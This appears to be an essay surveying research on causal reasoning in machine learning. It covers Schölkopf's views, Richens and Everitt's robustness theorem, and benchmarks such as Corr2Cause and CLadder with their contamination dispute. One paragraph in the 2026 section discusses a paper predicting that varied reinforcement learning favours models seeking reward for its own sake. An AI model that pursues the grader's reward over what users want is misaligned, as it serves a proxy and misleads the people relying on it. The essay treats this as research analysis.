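The stork example concerns data in which nobody intervened. A language model learns passively, by predicting text that other people wrote, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that such text can include the results of interventions. The results in a scientific paper are still experimental results for a reader who didn't run the experiment. The web contains many such records, including programmers' descriptions of which fix they tried and what happened.

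They first tested the idea on a small network that imitated an expert. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links. The expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, and then intervened to make a chosen variable as large as possible. In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the tests, the strongest influence on E ran through D, and the network had to choose its own interventions. Its reward was close to the best possible. Its choices also matched the optimal strategy more closely than those of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. The network had learned a way to find causes that also worked on a link that never appeared in its training data.

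They then tried Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a text game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties secretly determined the reward. The player could alter objects to find out which. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of the same two properties. The model then had to discover that the answer was now the third. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

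These are toy problems with few variables, and the imitation data contained many clean experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expect that systems that also learn by acting will develop more robust strategies, and they accept that hidden common causes remain a problem for any learner. In a December 2023 interview on the Causal Bandits Podcast, Lampinen added that ordinary text probably has far more correlations and fewer interventions than their training data, so language models may mostly learn correlational strategies. He also argued there that constraining a system's reasoning too tightly makes it more fragile, because the system fails when the world doesn't match the constraint.

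The paper argues against Judea Pearl's claim that a system optimizing some property of observed data stays at the level of association. It does not count against reading A, because a record of many experiments is not data from one fixed distribution. But it weakens reading B, because it describes a system that learned a causal strategy from ordinary imitation.

### What a robust agent must have learned

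Could a system be robust without any causal knowledge at all? Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that under certain conditions it could not. A world model is an internal model that lets a system predict the results of actions it has not taken. Their theorem is about an agent that makes a decision, receives a payoff that depends on its surroundings, and keeps making good decisions when those surroundings change. It has several assumptions:

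- The decision does not affect the surroundings that determine the payoff. Diagnosis fits this description, but steering a robot doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the result.
- At least one possible shift changes which decision is best.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its job easier, so whatever knowledge it needs here it would also need if it had to cope with unknown shifts.
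- It decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions on the variables in its environment, including hidden ones. A local intervention fixes or transforms a variable without regard to the others, and a mixture applies different interventions with stated probabilities.

Under these conditions, except in some finely balanced cases, someone who knows only the agent's decisions can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the payoff. If the agent is slightly less than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly wrong and may miss weak causal links. The error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall.

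A made-up case shows how decisions can give so much away. Suppose a doctor gains 1 point for treating a sick patient, loses 1 for treating a healthy one, and gets 0 for not treating. An exposure causes the disease with probability 0.8. The doctor cannot examine the patient, but knows that with probability $p$ someone has forced the exposure, and that otherwise someone has removed the disease. Treating is then worth

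$$p(0.8-0.2)-(1-p)=1.6p-1$$

on average, so a perfect doctor starts treating when $p$ passes 0.625. An onlooker who sees the switch at 0.625 can work backwards to the 0.8, which is the effect of the exposure. The proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole model.

This result is the strongest support for reading C, that any robust system ends up containing causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt say that it provides a theoretical justification for causal representation learning, the programme Schölkopf and his co-authors set out in 2021. But it doesn't support reading B, because the proof uses nothing about the agent's design or training. The result would hold equally for an agent with a hand-built causal graph and for a huge network trained on varied data. If anything, it suggests that a developer who achieves robustness by scale will also get a causal model.

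The theorem doesn't guarantee that scale will achieve it. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data do not determine the causal model, no agent can learn it from them, however strong the incentive. This is reading A, applied as a limit on every method. The theorem also assumes that the agent copes with an extremely wide range of shifts, and an agent that copes with fewer may need much less causal knowledge. In the disease example, if only the distribution of the exposure ever changes, $0.2X_1+0.8X_2$ remains the best predictor, and one can't tell from its weights whether $X_2$ is a symptom or a cause. The follow-up paper *General agents contain world models* (2025) has a similar exception, since an agent that is optimal but looks only one step ahead need not have learned how its actions change the world.

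### The evidence from 2026

In the 2021 paper, Schölkopf and his co-authors call machine learning "rather limited" at transfer to new problems, compared with animals. The remark goes back to his 2019 essay and now looks outdated. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). No one had solved the problem before, so the model could not have copied the solution.

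The evidence from software is broader. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation organization METR, introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. By November 2026, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. An agent working on software also intervenes constantly, changing a line, running the program and looking at what happens, much like the expert that the small network imitated.

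All this counts heavily against the claim about new problems and somewhat against reading B, because these abilities came from general training at scale. It is less informative about the kind of robustness that mainly concerns Schölkopf. Solving a geometry problem doesn't require a model to cope with changes such as a hospital using equipment different from that in the training data. A program usually gives quick, repeatable feedback, while a doctor may wait years to learn that a treatment was wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and warned that it may not extend to other tasks. Neither the proof nor the software tasks test whether a model can predict the effect of a physical intervention unlike any in its data.

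More varied training may also have a drawback. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) gives a mathematical account of how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward for its own sake. The paper is about training dynamics, so applying it to Schölkopf's argument is an inference. Ordinary training on varied data dropped the symptom because the symptom's meaning changed between hospitals. A grader that rewards the model in every training environment doesn't change in that way, so adding more environments gives the model no reason to stop relying on it. If the grader is absent when the model is in use, or rewards something other than what users want, the most stable feature of the training data will have been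 spurious.

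## Schölkopf on language models, and tests of their causal reasoning

Most of Schölkopf's comments on language models date from 2023 and 2024, before models that work through a problem step by step became common. In April 2023, a conference on causal learning in Tübingen held a round table on language models. He co-wrote the published results, *Causality in the time of LLMs* (2023), with Kun Zhang, Caroline Uhler and others. He states his own views more clearly in two interviews.

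Schölkopf discussed language models in *Don't chase after the Americans*, an interview with the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, ahead of a Christmas lecture, apparently in December 2023. He finds it "absolutely fascinating" how well the models work, and says they have absorbed what humanity has written down and are "a kind of distillation of this knowledge". But talking to one feels almost like talking to a person, so people credit it with properties it doesn't have, and he sees "a danger of thinking that the problem of intelligence is solved".

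He doesn't say which properties he means. Earlier in the interview he says that finding cause and effect is "impossible with data alone", but possible for someone who can intervene, and sometimes possible when conditions change by themselves. This is reading A, put more bluntly than in his papers. It doesn't count against language models in particular, since the texts they learn from include reports of interventions.

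### Acting in an imagined space

The other interview, the Causal Bandits Podcast's *From Physics to Causal AI & Back*, seems to be from spring 2024, since the host mentions the recent death of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. There Schölkopf concedes that AI researchers were sometimes "a little bit too fast with just dismissing stupid correlational learning". He calls today's models a very compelling demonstration of how far such learning can go. He thinks people may also rely on correlational learning for much of what they do, because explicit causal reasoning is too slow when, for example, a predator is coming. A hunter who has thrown a spear thousands of times no longer needs a mental model of its flight, though knowing the principles may still help when teaching a child.

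He also says that most of AI's impressive abilities are still large-scale pattern recognition, which was a common view in early 2024. That view is much harder to hold now that an AI model has disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, unless "pattern recognition" is defined so broadly that it no longer describes a limitation.

Schölkopf explains what he thinks is missing with an idea from Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, who said that thinking is acting in an imagined space. A system that thinks like this has to represent its own actions as well as what it perceives. Brains seem to do both, since they keep copies of the commands they send to the muscles. An animal can then combine a command with the scene in front of it and simulate the result, which allows learning "without having to risk your life every time".

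Schölkopf takes a condition for such a representation from the physicist Heinrich Hertz. He states it in words, but it is easy to write down. Let $s$ be the state of the world, $r(s)$ the system's representation of it, $a$ a real action and $\hat{a}$ the imagined version of that action. Then

$$r(a(s)) = \hat{a}(r(s))$$

Moving a cup and then looking at it should give the same result as looking at it first, then closing one's eyes and imagining the move. This condition doesn't depend on how the system acquired its representation, so a network trained on text could in principle meet it, though this would be difficult for actions that nobody has described.

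He then returns to the argument about reusable parts, using an example from biology. An apple reflects very different light in the morning and at midday, yet it looks the same to us. An animal that has learned to correct for the light can use the same module for pears and for faces. Animals have to reuse modules in this way because their experience and brains are limited, but engineers don't, he says, because "we just make the system bigger and bigger".

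This helps explain why large networks can do without a modular design, but it also weakens his case. If scarcity creates the pressure towards causal structure, that pressure is weaker for a company with most of the internet and an enormous computing budget. The argument then supports a claim only about learners that are short of data or memory. Reading C is about every robust system, so it has to rest on something else, such as Richens and Everitt's theorem.

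When the host asked for a message to causality researchers, Schölkopf answered that "we need compelling applications" to convince everyone else. He also told them not to be afraid of neural networks and to learn to train high-performance generative models. He had worked on causality for about twenty years, and his candid answer fits the mostly disappointing results of causal predictors on real data.

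Schölkopf and twelve co-authors are more assertive in a position paper from the same period, *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI* (Gupta, Gong and colleagues, 2024). They write that current general-purpose models "fail to accurately model physical interactions with the real world" and so are not sufficient for robots and other systems with bodies. They propose causality as a way to build accurate world models. Their claim is about physical action and the models of February 2024, so tests that use written questions cannot confirm or refute it.

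Since then he has done a good deal of work on language models. The publication list of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which he helped to found, includes *Counterfactual reasoning: an analysis of in-context emergence* (2025) and *CauSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of causal reasoning for scientific research. It also includes papers on making models safer, such as *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) and *Training with Honeypots* (2026). The titles of these safety papers don't mention causality, and they aren't evidence that he sees it as a remedy for the risks of AI. In June 2026 he was due to lecture in Finland on "From language models to causal world models: A tale of spurious correlations". Aalto University's *ELLIS Distinguished Lecture* announcement gives the abstract as "TBA", and the title alone doesn't show whether his view has changed.

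### Recalling causal facts

Researchers who test language models use "causal reasoning" for at least three abilities: recalling a causal fact, applying causal rules to information in the question, and finding causes in new data. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes retrieving causal knowledge from deducing new knowledge.

Language models' best-known early success at causal reasoning relied mainly on recall. Schölkopf's group in Tübingen had helped to assemble about a hundred pairs of variables with a known causal direction, such as altitude and temperature, to test algorithms that use only the numerical data. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of the variables instead of the data. It chose the right direction about 97% of the time, well ahead of the algorithms. But a model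 trained on text that says mountains are cold doesn't need any measurements to choose correctly. Kıcıman and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could fill in much of the dataset from memory, so its training data may have included the answers too.

In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues conjecture that language models succeed at causal questions only where text offers correlations between statements about causes. A model can learn these correlations without having a causal model of the things the statements describe. This is a plausible account of the altitude question. It is less damaging than it sounds, since most people also learned from others that smoking causes cancer. The interesting cases are those where the text lacks the answer or is misleading.

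Recall can still be useful. Nastl and Hardt had to sort features into causes and effects by hand, and a model trained on the medical literature could help with that, though it would have the same gaps as the literature. But knowing that one thing causes another doesn't tell you how large the effect is. Earlier work had mostly looked at causal direction, so in *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for estimating effect sizes.

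### Applying causal rules

Two benchmarks that Schölkopf created with Zhijing Jin and others in 2023 are meant to test causal reasoning rather than recall. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* introduced one of them, Corr2Cause. It has more than 200,000 samples, according to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025). Each sample lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, then proposes a causal relation. The model has to decide whether the relation must hold.

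A made-up question might involve three variables, with no hidden variables and no effects that happen to cancel out. If A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, the only graph that fits is A → C ← B, so "A causes C" is valid. If instead all three are correlated with one another, but A and C become independent once B is held fixed, three graphs fit: A → B → C, A ← B ← C, and A ← B → C. "A causes B" is then invalid, because it is true only in the first.

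Only about 15% of the proposed relations are valid, so a model that always answers "invalid" is right about 85% of the time. The benchmark therefore uses the F1 score, which combines the percentage of a model's "valid" answers that are correct with the percentage of valid relations that it finds. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, collected the old results and added reasoning models:

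| Corr2Cause | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6 |
| o3-mini | 66.3 |
| o3-mini, one prompt for each stage | 83.8 |

The 2023 experiments also included models trained on the benchmark. One of them, RoBERTa, scored 94.7, but fell to 55.5 when the researchers paraphrased the questions. GPT-3 fell from 85.5 to 47.0 when they renamed the variables. These models had learned spurious features of the test, and they failed under distribution shift, as Schölkopf would expect. The reasoning models did much better than GPT-4 without training on the benchmark, but they had help from a prompt that set out the steps of a standard method, the PC algorithm. It removes the link between any two variables that are independent under some condition, then works out which of the remaining links have a fixed direction. The best result in the table came from o3-mini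 when it received each stage of the algorithm as a separate task.

The other benchmark, CLadder, has 10,112 yes-or-no questions about associations, interventions and counterfactuals. Each question describes a causal graph, usually gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether an action would make an outcome more likely. Some of the stories contradict common sense or use nonsense words, so that a model can't rely on what it has read. In 2023 GPT-4 got 70.4% right with a prompt that took it through the steps of causal inference. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2025) ran two open reasoning models on the full set with a similar prompt. Qwen3 scored 84.2% and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0%. When the two could criticize each other's answers, they reached 89.4% and 87.4%.

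### The dispute over CLadder

Scores had risen further by 2026. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) doubt that these scores show any causal reasoning. They used CLadder's public software to generate 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on surface features such as question length, certain phrases and which of two probabilities was larger. The classifier got 87% right.

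| Percentage correct | Random forest | GPT-4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 86.8 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 94.7 |
| Average effect of an action | 96.8 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Effect on those who were treated | 99.0 | 74.3 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| Collider bias | 100 | 62.5 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| Deterministic counterfactuals | 48.6 | 67.1 | 70.1 | 94.0 |

A classifier only has to detect the word "not" to get a perfect score on collider bias. In a typical question of this type, talent and effort both help students get into an elite institution. Among those admitted, the two have a correlation of −0.66, because a less talented student must usually have worked harder to get in. The question is then whether talent affects effort. In CLadder the correct answer is always no, unless the question asks whether talent does *not* affect effort.

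The questions about the average effect of an action have a more serious flaw. They usually give the probability of the outcome with and without the action, and comparing those two numbers nearly always produces the right answer, so the questions barely test the difference between observing and acting. To test it, they would have to include cases where the simple comparison misleads, like one in Schölkopf's undated lecture slides, *Causality*. In that example, Italy had a higher overall death rate among confirmed cases than China early in the Covid-19 pandemic, but a lower one in every age group.

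Clarke and colleagues then deleted information from the questions. Removing the background conditions, the causal graph or both lowered five leading models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. They argue that a model that was really reasoning would have dropped to 50%, and that the most likely explanation for the high scores is that the models saw CLadder questions in training and learned the patterns. The models could have seen the questions, since copies of the dataset have been online since 2023. In a further experiment, four small open models that had scored between 52% and 64% all scored above 94% after training on 16,000 CLadder examples.

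The deletions are weaker evidence of earlier exposure to CLadder than they seem, because a model can beat 50% without it. If one of two probabilities is missing and the other is 0.9, the missing one is probably lower, so a sensible guess will be right more than half the time. With no numbers at all, a model can still guess from general knowledge whether smoking raises or lowers the risk of a disease, though such recall is still a problem for the benchmark.

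The scores by type of question don't fit the explanation well either. If the models had learned the patterns that the random forest uses, they should do best where those patterns are strongest. Yet GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored only 58.6% on collider bias, where one word reveals the answer, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored ten points below the forest on effects on the treated. On deterministic counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened in a system without chance, the forest did no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94%. Reasoning raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points, although its exposure to the benchmark was presumably the same with and without reasoning. GPT-5.5 also did as well on the original stories that contradict common sense (95.2%) as on the ordinary ones. The models may have learned subtler patterns than the forest did, but calculation seems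 the simpler explanation for much of this.

Clarke and colleagues have better evidence that the models are brittle with reasoning off. They ran individual questions 100 times on GPT-5.2, apparently in that mode. On one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" cut accuracy from 100% to about zero. On an almost identical question, accuracy was 8% before any edit. They also used CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. But the prompt demanded a one-word answer, so these results are not strong evidence that CLadder scores don't carry over. It is also odd that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 did equally badly, and someone should repeat the test with a different prompt.

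Other 2026 tests have mixed results. *METER* (2026) excludes questions that models can answer without reading the accompanying text, which deals with much of the recall problem. It concludes that the models lack robust causal reasoning from context. Irrelevant details mislead them about what causes what, and on harder questions they stray from the text. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) measures how often a model answers a question about an intervention as if it were about a correlation, which is the web shop's mistake with the rucksack. Better models generally make this error less often, though the small GPT-5.4-nano made it more often than the much older GPT-3.5.

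### Finding causes in new data

CLadder gives a model a causal graph and a list of probabilities, but someone who wants to know why patients in one hospital recover faster doesn't start with these. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that such tests measure only how accurately a model carries out an inference once it has everything it needs. Corr2Cause leaves out the graph but states every independence as a fact.

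With real data, researchers have to estimate those independences from a limited sample. Schölkopf warns in his slides that this can become "arbitrarily hard" when the relations between variables are complicated. A perfect score on Corr2Cause would mean that a model could carry out, without outside software, the PC algorithm, which ordinary software has run for decades. Standard discovery software mostly found no causes in Nastl and Hardt's data, and executing the algorithms better would not have changed that.

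Choosing the variables is also part of the problem, and for Schölkopf it may be the harder part. In the podcast he compares it to learning chess by watching, without being told what the pieces are or where they stand. A camera image doesn't come with a list of objects, so a learner has to discover them, perhaps by seeing what moves together when someone pushes something. At the time of the podcast, he was writing a book on causal representation learning, the field that studies this problem. Written benchmarks don't test this step, because their variables are already named.

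Lampinen and colleagues' text game came closer to discovery, but it had only three candidate causes. Newer benchmarks go further. *ACED-Bench* (2026) tests how AI agents acquire causal evidence and act on it, and *CausalDS* (2026) tests agents that do data science. Hertz's condition suggests a stricter test, in which a model would predict the result of an experiment that nobody has yet done or described, and a laboratory would then run the experiment.
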